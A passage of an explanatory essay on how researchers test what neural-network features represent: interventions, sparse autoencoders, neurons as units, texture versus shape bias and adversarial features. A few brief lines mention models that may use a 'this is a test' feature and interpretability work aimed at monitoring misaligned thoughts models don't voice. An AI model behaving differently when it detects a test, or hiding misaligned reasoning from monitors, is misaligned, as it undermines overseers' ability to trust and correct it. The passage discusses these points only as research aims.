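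Amplification is the easiest of the three to misread. Yetman mentions a "brain sciences" feature in Claude. When researchers held it at a high value, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science. Yetman thinks such features appear to meet all four conditions. The result shows that a strong activation can change the output, but the feature might have no noticeable effect at the levels it normally reaches. Very large activations can also push later layers into states they never enter in ordinary use.

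### Testing for misrepresentation

Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with an input that the network gets wrong. In an invented example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until plausible probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping their outputs for other properties the same. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to "grammatical", the original activation misrepresented the word by this test.

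A researcher can also induce an error. Neel Nanda and colleagues added a vector to Othello-GPT's activations that changed the probe's reading of one square from "yours" to "mine". The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, although the transcript it was given hadn't changed. This is much better evidence than a drop in performance, because the researchers could predict which mistakes the model should make.

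*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies criteria like Harding's to a network that classifies whether things, such as the expressions on two faces, are the same. When part of the network treats two different inputs as the same and the network outputs the wrong label, it is natural to say that this part misrepresented the inputs, and perhaps that the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong label.

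None of these tests settles whether a state is about the world or about the input, because the researcher supplies the standard of correctness. Suppose the researcher thinks that $Z$ is the presence of a living dog and, for the poster of a dog that annotators labelled "dog", moves the activation towards "no dog". If the researcher judges the output by the annotators' label, it gets worse, so the test finds no misrepresentation. If the researcher judges it by whether a living dog is present, it improves, so the test finds misrepresentation. Harding stipulates the task to avoid the question of how a model's states come to be about the world, and notes that all the properties the account discusses can be understood as properties of language.

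### A probe that succeeds and a removal that does nothing

Suppose a linear probe detects dogs from one layer of an image classifier with 95% accuracy. A researcher projects out the direction the probe used, and the classifier's classifications don't change.

By Freiesleben's definition, the direction doesn't represent dogs, because removing it doesn't change the role "dog" plays in the network's predictions. Another part of the network might still represent dogs.

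Harding's account first requires checking that the removal worked. If a new probe can still read "dog" from the altered activations with 90% accuracy, the researcher has removed too little to test for use. If every plausible probe fails and the classifier's answers still don't change, the layer carries information about dogs that the classifier doesn't use for this task. It might use the same information for another task, such as describing the picture.

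Yetman would accept that the information is present and exploitable, but would not conclude that the direction has no causal role. The classifier's answer may be overdetermined, like a house fire started by burning grease and a lightning strike at the same moment. Yetman suggests rerunning the model on the same inputs and testing one candidate cause each time, but the researcher also needs to remove candidates together. In the table below, the network answers "dog" if the parts it uses add up to more than 2, and each part it uses contributes 3.

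| Parts the network uses | None removed | A removed | B removed | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6, "dog" | 3, "dog" | 3, "dog" | 0, not "dog" |
| B only | 3, "dog" | 3, "dog" | 0, not "dog" | 0, not "dog" |
| A third part, C | 3, "dog" | 3, "dog" | 3, "dog" | 3, "dog" |

Removing A alone makes no difference in any of the three networks. Removing A and B separately gives the same results in the first network, where both matter, as in the last, where neither does, so distinguishing these two networks requires removing A and B together.

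David Bau and colleagues matched units in image classifiers to concepts by measuring how far each unit's strongest activations overlapped with regions that people had marked. They counted a unit as a match if the overlap was at least 4% of the combined area, and Freiesleben found only about 30% overlap in their best examples. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing individual units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, and counts this against the claim that they represent airplanes. The low overlaps are a good reason for doubt, but his inference about removal may be wrong, because if the units compensate for each other, removing all of them could do far more damage than the single removals suggest.

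How much a model relies on a feature can also change during a game of Othello. Near the end, almost every empty square is a legal move, and Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board. Removing the board information at that stage might change the model's predictions very little, even though the model depends on it earlier in the game.

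### Triggers and effects

A feature's triggers are the inputs that activate it, and its effects are what its activation does to the output. Researchers usually label features by their triggers, but the two can differ because earlier layers determine when a feature is active, while later layers determine how it affects the output. Hoang and colleagues credit a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues with distinguishing "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the input, from "output features", which affect the output in ways people can understand. Someone who chooses features by their triggers can therefore miss the ones that would change the output as desired.

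Suppose photographs of dogs activate a feature whose main effect is to make the word "leash" more likely. Neander's theory bases content on what a state responds to, which suggests that the feature represents dogs or their visible traits. Millikan's theory bases content on the conditions under which later layers used the state successfully, which might be that a pet was on a walk.

Hoang and colleagues studied SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They call a feature "value-like" if it is associated with fixed information, such as the country that a city is in, and "pointer-like" if it is associated with an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their tasks, the prompt gives a random string of words and then repeats its beginning, and the model has to produce the word that came next. A feature that supports this copying has no fixed word to promote,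 because the right answer depends on the string.

To find pointer-like features, the researchers looked for ones active in at least 90% of a task's examples, across nearly all of its prompt families. They then removed each set of features at the last position of the prompt, using only examples the model had answered correctly. As a control, they removed 20 sets of the same size, made up of other features with similar activity. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the chosen features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls did. In a task where the model had to give the label that went with certain trigger words, removing nine features from one type of SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while the controls left it at 93.6% on average. The smallest effect was in the copying task with another type of SAE, where accuracy fell to 95.7%, against 98.3% for the controls.

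This is strong evidence that the model uses the sets, though not that it needs every feature in them. (Whether SAE features are real units of the network is a further question.)

Hoang and colleagues also removed single features in many different contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next word changed. Removing an SAE feature always changes the layer's activation along the same line, but later layers combine that change with the rest of the prompt, so the effect on the output can vary. For each feature, they averaged the cosine similarity between its effects in every pair of contexts. An average near 1 means that the feature pushes the output in nearly the same direction across contexts.

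Few features came close to having a single effect that a researcher could name. Pointer-like features mostly had diffuse effects. The effects of value-like features more often had some structure, but they usually spread over several directions. A feature can thus have a clear label and a causal role without having a single nameable effect.

### Steering visual categories

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, intervened directly on visual categories in six models that take both images and text. For each concept, they used 100 pairs of images, with the concept present in only one image of each pair. For objects such as cats, the pairs came from image-editing datasets. They recorded the activation at the last token for each image and averaged the differences within pairs to get a concept vector. They then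 added this vector at one layer while the model processed a new input, and checked whether the model mentioned the concept.

The table gives the success rate at the best layer, averaged over the six models. The spread score is close to 0 if the successes come from only a few layers and close to 1 if all layers do about equally well.

| Type of concept | Example | Success rate | Spread across layers |
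|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Cat | 59% | 0.07 |
| Visual style | Cartoon | 26% | 0.34 |
| Emotion | Happiness | 75% | 0.34 |
| Abstract concept | Justice | 25% | 0.43 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the models store objects in a few specific layers and abstract concepts across the whole network, but this contrast depends heavily on counting explicit mentions. Their other measures don't support such a sharp contrast. When they scored how similar the model's text was in meaning to the concept, the spread was between 0.02 and 0.05 for all four types. When they measured the boost to the concept's internal score, it was about 0.9 or higher for all four.

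Explicit mentions also don't show what the vector carries. If adding the "cat" vector makes a model mention a cat, the vector might carry the information that a cat is in the picture, or it might only make the model more likely to say "cat". For objects, the best layers formed two clusters, one in the middle of the network and one at the end, and the second explanation seems especially plausible for the late cluster. A better test would check other consequences, such as whether the model also becomes more likely to say that the animal in the picture has whiskers.

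When Deng and colleagues also subtracted the vectors, the models mentioned the objects much less often. The researchers take this to show that the vectors are necessary for naming the objects. But subtracting a fixed vector can do more than remove information. Subtracting 6 from an activation with a value of 4 along the cat direction gives −2, which may push the model away from "cat" instead of leaving it without information about cats. Oddly, the internal score for the object's name rose sharply in the deeper layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the models compensated by attending more to the image, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from the interventions and haven't observed it.

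Their last experiment used geometry problems. They extracted a vector for auxiliary lines, the extra lines that people draw to solve such problems, and added it in the same way. Words for relations, such as "parallel", became more likely, but words for actions, such as "connect", did not. Accuracy hardly improved, with a gain of only 1.6% for the best-performing model. The vector affected how the models described a figure but barely affected how well they solved the problem, so the claim that they represent auxiliary lines needs qualification.

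### How far the results generalize

An intervention experiment measures an effect on particular prompts in a particular model. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the probability of "dog" by 10 percentage points on 60 prompts and raises it by 10 points on 40 others. The average effect is a drop of 2 points, but no prompt changed by that amount. Hoang and colleagues cite studies in which steering sometimes pushed the output the opposite way from what the researchers intended. They argue that researchers should treat a feature's triggers, its causal importance and the consistency of its effects as separate questions. Their own results come from one layer of one small model, and they caution that they did not sample every possible context.

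Results may not carry over to other models either. Deng and colleagues found that the best layers for steering followed similar patterns in the small and large versions of Gemma 3, but differed considerably between model families. Their method also assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction, which they acknowledge may not hold for highly abstract concepts. The low success rate for "justice" could mean that the models barely represent it, or that they represent it in a form that adding a vector can't activate.

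Ayonrinde and Jaburi build a similar limit into their definition of a good explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the model's outputs. It is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a particular distribution of inputs. An explanation could therefore be faithful over one distribution but not another. If an auditor has shown that a model uses a "this is a test" feature on a thousand obvious tests, they still have to find out whether the model uses it the same way on realistic ones.

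## Whether the feature is a real unit of the network

Researchers can intervene on a network by moving its activations along any direction they choose. Amplifying a direction that an SAE found may therefore change the output even if the network never handles that direction as a separate item. The direction could come from one of many possible ways to divide a state that the network uses as a whole. If so, labelling one of the parts "dog" doesn't give the network a state that is about dogs.

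Each neuron in a language model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers is a unit in a straightforward sense. It adds up its inputs and puts the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons' sums together first would change the computation. The residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, has no natural axes of this kind. Rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give a model that behaves almost identically. A direction in the residual stream can therefore be a unit only because of how the network uses it.

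### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Early attempts to interpret neurons in language models had little success. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

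The leading explanation was superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write a layer's activation as

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its direction, and $h$ has fewer than $d$ dimensions. Suppose that two neurons store three features, "dog", "car" and "piano", along directions 120° apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of $h$ with the feature's direction and replace any negative result with zero.

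| Active features | The two neurons | Readings for dog, car, piano |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active, too low when two are, and useless when all three are, so the scheme works only if the features rarely occur together. The first neuron's activation rises for dogs and falls for cars and pianos, so no single meaning fits it.

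The scheme also needs the cut-off at zero. Shi and colleagues note that when two features share one dimension, a purely linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each. A readout with a cut-off approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer.

However, a neuron can respond to several features without any superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both, but the features don't interfere with each other. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore weak evidence that the network has packed more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

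### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

If the meaningful directions don't line up with neurons, researchers have to search for them, and an SAE is a way of searching. In the notation of Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, lightly simplified, it computes

$$f = \tau(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Here $x$ is the network's activation, and $f$ lists how active each SAE unit is. The function $\tau$ sets low values to zero, so most entries of $f$ are zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the units' directions, which conventionally have length 1, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ come from training. In Anthropic's early version, training reduced a loss of roughly this form:

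$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

Neither term mentions what the network does with $x$. Suppose that a network has perpendicular directions for "brown" and "dog", and that a sentence about a brown dog produces $x = (1, 1)$. Two dictionaries can both reconstruct it perfectly:

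| Units in the dictionary | Active units | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| "Brown", "dog" | "Brown" at 1, "dog" at 1 | 2 |
| "Brown", "dog", "brown dog" | "Brown dog" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower loss, although by assumption the network has only two directions. Its "dog" unit doesn't activate for brown dogs. A researcher who tested that unit would conclude that it isn't invariant to coat colour, even though the activation along the network's own dog direction is still 1. Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption, because a more specific unit activates in place of a general one.

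### Dictionaries that depend on the analysis

Dictionary size affects which units researchers find. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* cites Anthropic's work on Claude, where an SAE with about a million units had one "San Francisco" unit, one with four million had two, and one with 34 million had eleven. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions in a first one's dictionary and found that many of those directions broke down further. For instance, a unit for Einstein broke down into units for scientists, Germany and famous people.

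Finer units would be less worrying if each one responded to something different. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested this on five coffee units in a single layer of Llama 3.1. For each unit, the researchers picked ten terms that fitted its automatic label particularly well, such as "WiFi" for a unit about café culture. The units showed no tendency to respond most strongly to their own terms, as they would have if the labels had captured real differences.

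The training run matters too, since some features almost never reappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues changed the random seed.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested how much an SAE's success depends on learning the right directions. They froze or constrained parts of the SAE so that its directions stayed at or near their random starting values. Shi and colleagues report that these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Hoang and colleagues report that they also did about as well at editing the model's behaviour and at sparse probing, which predicts a property from a few units.

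Trained SAEs may still find something that random ones miss. The usual evaluations may be too easy to reveal it, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions probably contains some that correlate with almost any common topic. But a good score on these evaluations can't show that a unit belongs to the network, since a random direction can score nearly as well.

### A yellow shovel is still a shovel

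Bolik and colleagues looked at all the units that are active at once. They gave language models sentences such as "This is a shovel", then added up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel", and recorded which SAE units were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the units active for the bare noun switched off, although adding "yellow" should bring in units for yellow and leave the shovel units on. More switched off as adjectives were added, and the pattern held across 200 sets of phrases and models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

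Part of this loss comes from counting units as either on or off. In a small Gemma model that Bolik and colleagues examined closely, up to about 60% of the lost units had been active at an earlier layer. Around 80% of these were close to the activation threshold on the noun when they switched off, so small changes may have pushed many of them below it. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same trends. Interference between overlapping directions also seems too weak to explain losses this large.

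The result means that an SAE unit switching off is poor evidence that the network has stopped representing the category. It doesn't show that the models stop representing the shovel, because Bolik and colleagues didn't test whether a model could still answer questions about it. There might also be good reasons for a model to process a yellow shovel differently from a shovel in general.

The same study compared the models' categories with people's. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin. If SAE units correspond to human concepts, the units active for "bird" should overlap more with those active for "robin" than with those active for "penguin". For most categories, the correlation between this overlap and people's typicality judgements was close to zero. SAE units were also no better than the raw activations at sorting words into human categories.

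Hoang and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2026) in which tiny adversarial changes to the input changed which concepts an SAE appeared to detect. This could mean that the SAE is fragile, or that the changes caused an error in the network and the SAE correctly reflected it. To find out which, a researcher would have to check whether the network's behaviour changed along with the detected concepts.

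### The coffee unit that fires on "coffin"

One unit in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 has the automatic label "references to coffee", but it fires on the text fragment "coff", including in "coffin". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that, with this unit suppressed, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" when given a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. Another unit, labelled as being about Morocco, responds to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals".

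These units can be real even though their labels are wrong. The casket result is some evidence that the network has a state tied to the string "coff", because suppressing the unit removed the word without changing the subject of the sentence. It also counts against the claim that the unit is about coffee, and shows that a unit can be stable across sentences while tracking only spelling. By contrast, a coffee unit in layer 18 also responded to passages about coffee in German and Japanese.

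Other examples are harder to explain as bad labelling. One unit labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" was active on more than 96% of tokens. It is hard to think of a category present that often, so the unit may reflect how the SAE reconstructs activations more than anything the model represents. The study used hand-picked examples from one model, so it doesn't show how common such units are.

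### Better dictionaries and useful ones

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the problems come from how researchers have trained them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several kinds of SAE on sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known. They controlled how often two properties occurred together, for example by making most science sentences positive.

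The SAEs generally did best when trained on the differences between activations for pairs of sentences in which the properties changed. SAEs trained this way identified the properties about equally well even when two of them always occurred together in the training data, so some of the instability probably comes from the training method. But a property was usually spread over many units, and a classifier typically needed about ten of them to reach its best performance. Steering the top unit for one property also often affected other properties. When the researchers already knew which property they wanted, ordinary probes usually identified it better than the SAEs did.

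Another possibility is that SAEs work on spans of text that are too short. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a unit that fires on "wait" both when a model changes its mind during reasoning and in the sentence "Please wait by the entrance", so it could be mistaken for a unit that represents changing one's mind. The researchers averaged a model's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before training an SAE on them. Of 1,000 sampled units, 34.8% responded to a shared meaning that no simple rule about wording could explain, against 17.2% for a comparable SAE trained on single tokens. With the telltale words removed, the new SAE detected 66% of the cases in which a model changed course, while the token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

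These are large gains, but averaging over a passage also removes much of the variation between individual words, so the averaging itself produces some of the units' steadiness. The model also doesn't pass this average to its next layer. An SAE can therefore get better at detecting what a passage is about while its units become less plausible as states that the network uses.

For many purposes, it hardly matters whether the unit is unique. Someone who wants to search documents or monitor a model for dangerous topics needs a signal that works, and several different dictionaries could provide one. Even an auditor might be satisfied with a unit that reliably shows when a model is treating its situation as a test. Uniqueness matters for the stronger claim that the model has a particular state whose function is to represent that category.

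### The strong feature hypothesis

Some of a network's workings may consist of neat features even if not all of them do. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent many things as directions, and the evidence for it is good. The strong version holds that they represent everything this way. The strong feature hypothesis adds that every direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation, and it is much harder to defend than the weak version. If it were true, a complete catalogue of directions would describe the whole computation, and developers could check a model's safety by going through the catalogue.

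It is unclear what would count as a single meaning. "Greyhound", for example, could be a separate concept from "dog" or a variety of it. A larger dictionary of features won't necessarily settle this. If a network combines three colours with three shapes, six directions are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a larger dictionary could list all nine combinations. In the limit, it could have a unit for every example in the data and so merely copy the data.

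Some internal states may also have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program often uses a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step. The counter is a real variable, but it doesn't correspond to any property of the program's input or output. A network could have similar states, and researchers would understand them only by working out the procedure they belong to. A direction could also do different things in different procedures, so no single label would describe all of its uses.

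A system can act on something without having a separate state that represents it. Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program that chooses a move through deep search may have a state that records its choice but none that records its reasons. Many animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal anywhere. A network could respond correctly to dogs across many tasks using many specialised circuits, with no "dog" unit for an SAE to find.

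*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) provides some experimental support for this scepticism. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. If a direction stood for a concept, applying it more strongly should have produced more of that concept, and adding two directions should have produced both concepts. However, Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd effects, so the experiments show that networks can respond to directions in complicated ways, but not that their ordinary features behave this way.

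Anthropic did much to popularise the catalogue approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that its interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components. Over the past year, the team has instead moved towards work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned thoughts that they don't put into words.

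### The return to neurons

In an essay, Cammarata re-examines the evidence that turned researchers away from neurons. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

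Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new one were. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

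Concepts split in networks as well as in dictionaries, so splitting alone doesn't show that a unit is artificial. But an analyst chooses the width of an SAE, whereas a network's width is a fact about the network.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each side a "pole". A preliminary audit suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a natural way for a neuron to grow. This growth explains why the triggers share a neuron, but not whether the neuron represents one thing or a disjunction.

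Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what triggers them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron fits this finding even though its triggers are unrelated, because it promotes the same name each time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

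Neurons are practical units too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Being able to interpret individual neurons isn't much help if thousands of them matter at every step. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE units (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also conclude that neurons are sparse, and that researchers can describe them concisely and predict when they fire (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They tested sparsity in a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Keeping only the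 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

That figure comes from one model, so the blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23. With the same allowance for extra loss, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons, because it has far more of them. Larger models are therefore proportionally sparser, but explaining one of their predictions requires examining more neurons.

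Neurons could be real units of the network even if superposition occurs elsewhere in it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not in the neurons. This would help explain why *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that most SAE units had no closely matching neuron in any earlier layer. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a direction there could combine the contributions of many readable neurons.

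### When a feature doesn't recur

A dog unit can appear in one SAE training run and not in another, even though the network hasn't changed. Suppose one run produces a unit for "dog" and another produces units for "small brown dog" and other specific kinds of dog. If the network has perpendicular directions for "small", "brown" and "dog", the direction that combines all three equally has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the dog direction. That is below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues required for a match, so the dog unit would count as missing from the second run. But both runs used the same activations from the network, and the random seed of an SAE trained afterwards can't affect whether the network represents dogs.

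If a unit doesn't recur, that therefore counts against the unit the method produced, and we shouldn't treat its exact boundaries, or its failure to activate on certain dogs, as facts about the network. The network may still represent dogs along a direction that the second dictionary divides differently, through a group of neurons, or tacitly. Someone whose only evidence that the network represents dogs was the original unit would need to find out whether the network carries and uses information about dogs in one of these other forms.

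Finding the same feature in every run doesn't prove that it is a real unit of the network. Every run uses the same loss and the same data, so a feature such as "brown dog" could appear each time because it lowers the loss in reconstructing the activations. Neurons avoid this problem, since everyone who examines the same network finds the same ones, but a dog neuron still has to pass the same tests for information, use and error as any other candidate.

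## Which category: the kind itself or something that goes with it

Even if a dog neuron passes those tests and we accept that its content lies outside the image, it could still be about something other than dogs. Dogs in ordinary photographs nearly always have dog fur and a dog-shaped outline, so neurons for the animal, the fur and the outline would all fire on almost the same pictures. Philosophers call two properties coextensive when exactly the same things have them. A standard example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which supposedly pick out the same animals although they mean different things.

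### Finding cases that disagree

To find out which property a feature follows, a researcher needs inputs that have one of the properties without the others.

| Picture | Dog? | Dog-like fur? | Dog-shaped outline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car | No | No | No |
| Shaggy rug | No | Yes | No |
| Bronze statue of a dog | No | No | Yes |
| Shaved dog, curled up | Yes | No | No |

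A neuron that fires for the ordinary dog and not for the car fits all three descriptions. The last three rows distinguish the descriptions, because each one predicts a response to only one of those three pictures. A large collection of photographs may contain very few such cases, so adding more photographs of the usual sort won't help much. Ten candidate properties would give 1,024 possible combinations, and the researcher might still have overlooked the right property, as with the colour of the ripe apples.

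The result can mislead if the neuron combines several cues. Suppose a dog neuron gives dog fur a weight of 0.6 and a dog's outline a weight of 0.4, and a cat neuron gives the same weights to cat fur and a cat's outline. If a picture shows a cat's outline filled with dog fur, the dog neuron's activation is 0.6 and the cat neuron's is 0.4. If the network chooses the label of the more active neuron, it will label every such picture "dog", even though outline has two thirds as much weight as fur.

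Some properties always occur together in the things a network handles. Every triangle with equal sides also has equal angles, so no triangle could show whether a unit responds to the sides or the angles. A non-square rhombus could, because it has equal sides but unequal angles. But if the network was trained only on triangles, its response to a rhombus may not reveal what the unit represented all along. The same doubt applies to any artificial picture that separates fur from outline. It can show which cue drives the response, but we need a theory of content, such as one based on training history, to determine what the feature represents.

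### Texture and shape

The best-known experiment of this kind is now history, but it set the terms for later work. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They asked people and four convolutional networks (CNNs) to sort the pictures into 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified the original pictures, so they could recognise both cues separately. The score was

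$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that matched the shape and the texture.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, has a dog-head neuron that seemed to respond to a head-like arrangement and not just to fur. A network may therefore contain units that are sensitive to arrangement even if its final answers depend mostly on texture. Researchers would have to run the test on the neuron itself to find out what it responds to.

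Training on ImageNet did little to make the networks rely on shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet's photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every training image the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The patch network's score fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. It could still classify ordinary photographs, though less accurately. So two networks with the same architecture can both classify elephants correctly even if one relies mainly on skin texture and the other mainly on shape.

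Recent work has weakened the conclusion about texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the "textures" also contained colour and pieces of outline, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of textures that contain shape. Some of the original texture pictures were rows of whole objects, such as bottles, so a network could have recognised a small bottle by its shape and still been scored as following texture. The score also leaves out answers that match neither cue. A network that follows shape on 20 pictures in a thousand and texture on 80 gets the same 20% shape score as one that follows shape on 200 and texture on 800.

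*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) still found that networks such as ResNet-50 favour texture on 70–80% of trials. But when the researchers removed texture from the background, leaving it only inside the object's silhouette, the shape bias of ordinary networks rose about as much as training on stylized images had raised it. The networks hadn't changed, so the shape-bias score must partly measure how much texture is in the picture.

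Texture bias isn't a fixed property of neural networks. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes another way to increase reliance on shape, by modelling training on how human vision develops. The four networks in the table date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores are a poor guide to the multimodal models of late 2026.

Controlling for one cue that goes with a category can leave another uncontrolled. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Represent Semantic Category in Object Images*, used 54 greyscale pictures from six categories, such as animals and tools, with the same nine types of outline in each category. For each layer of four networks, they checked whether pictures from the same category produced more similar activations than pictures from different ones. Activations matched category most closely in the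 final layer, where the match was closer than for outline. In a second set of pictures, with shapes classed as elongated or compact, activations matched category at best as closely as they matched shape.

Zeman and colleagues conclude that the networks represent category independently of low-level shape. Their results support this, but the animals in the pictures also had the surface textures of animals. Geirhos and colleagues found that much the same architectures often rely more on texture than on shape to classify images, so texture could explain part of the result.

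### Patterns that people cannot see

A feature may also track a property that no experimenter would think to list. Researchers can make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Such altered pictures are called adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of them work by changing patterns that do predict the category.

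Let $y$ be $+1$ for a dog and $-1$ for a cat, and let $f(x)$ measure how strongly a pattern is present in image $x$, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The pattern is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, the average of $y$ times $f(x)$, is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the most damaging small change $\delta$ to every image:

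$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

Suppose the shape of the ears scores 0.5, and the adversary can lower this only to 0.4. A faint pattern in the pixels scores 0.6, but the adversary can lower this to −0.3. Nothing in ordinary training favors the ears, because the faint pattern is the better predictor unless the adversary tampers with it.

To test whether such patterns exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this to every image, giving all images of one class the same wrong label. Then they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

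On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers picked the wrong labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%. Normal training gave 95.3%. The lower figure is more convincing because, in that experiment, a network that learned from the visible animals would have learned to call dogs "cats". Its success on real photographs must therefore have come from patterns that people can't see.

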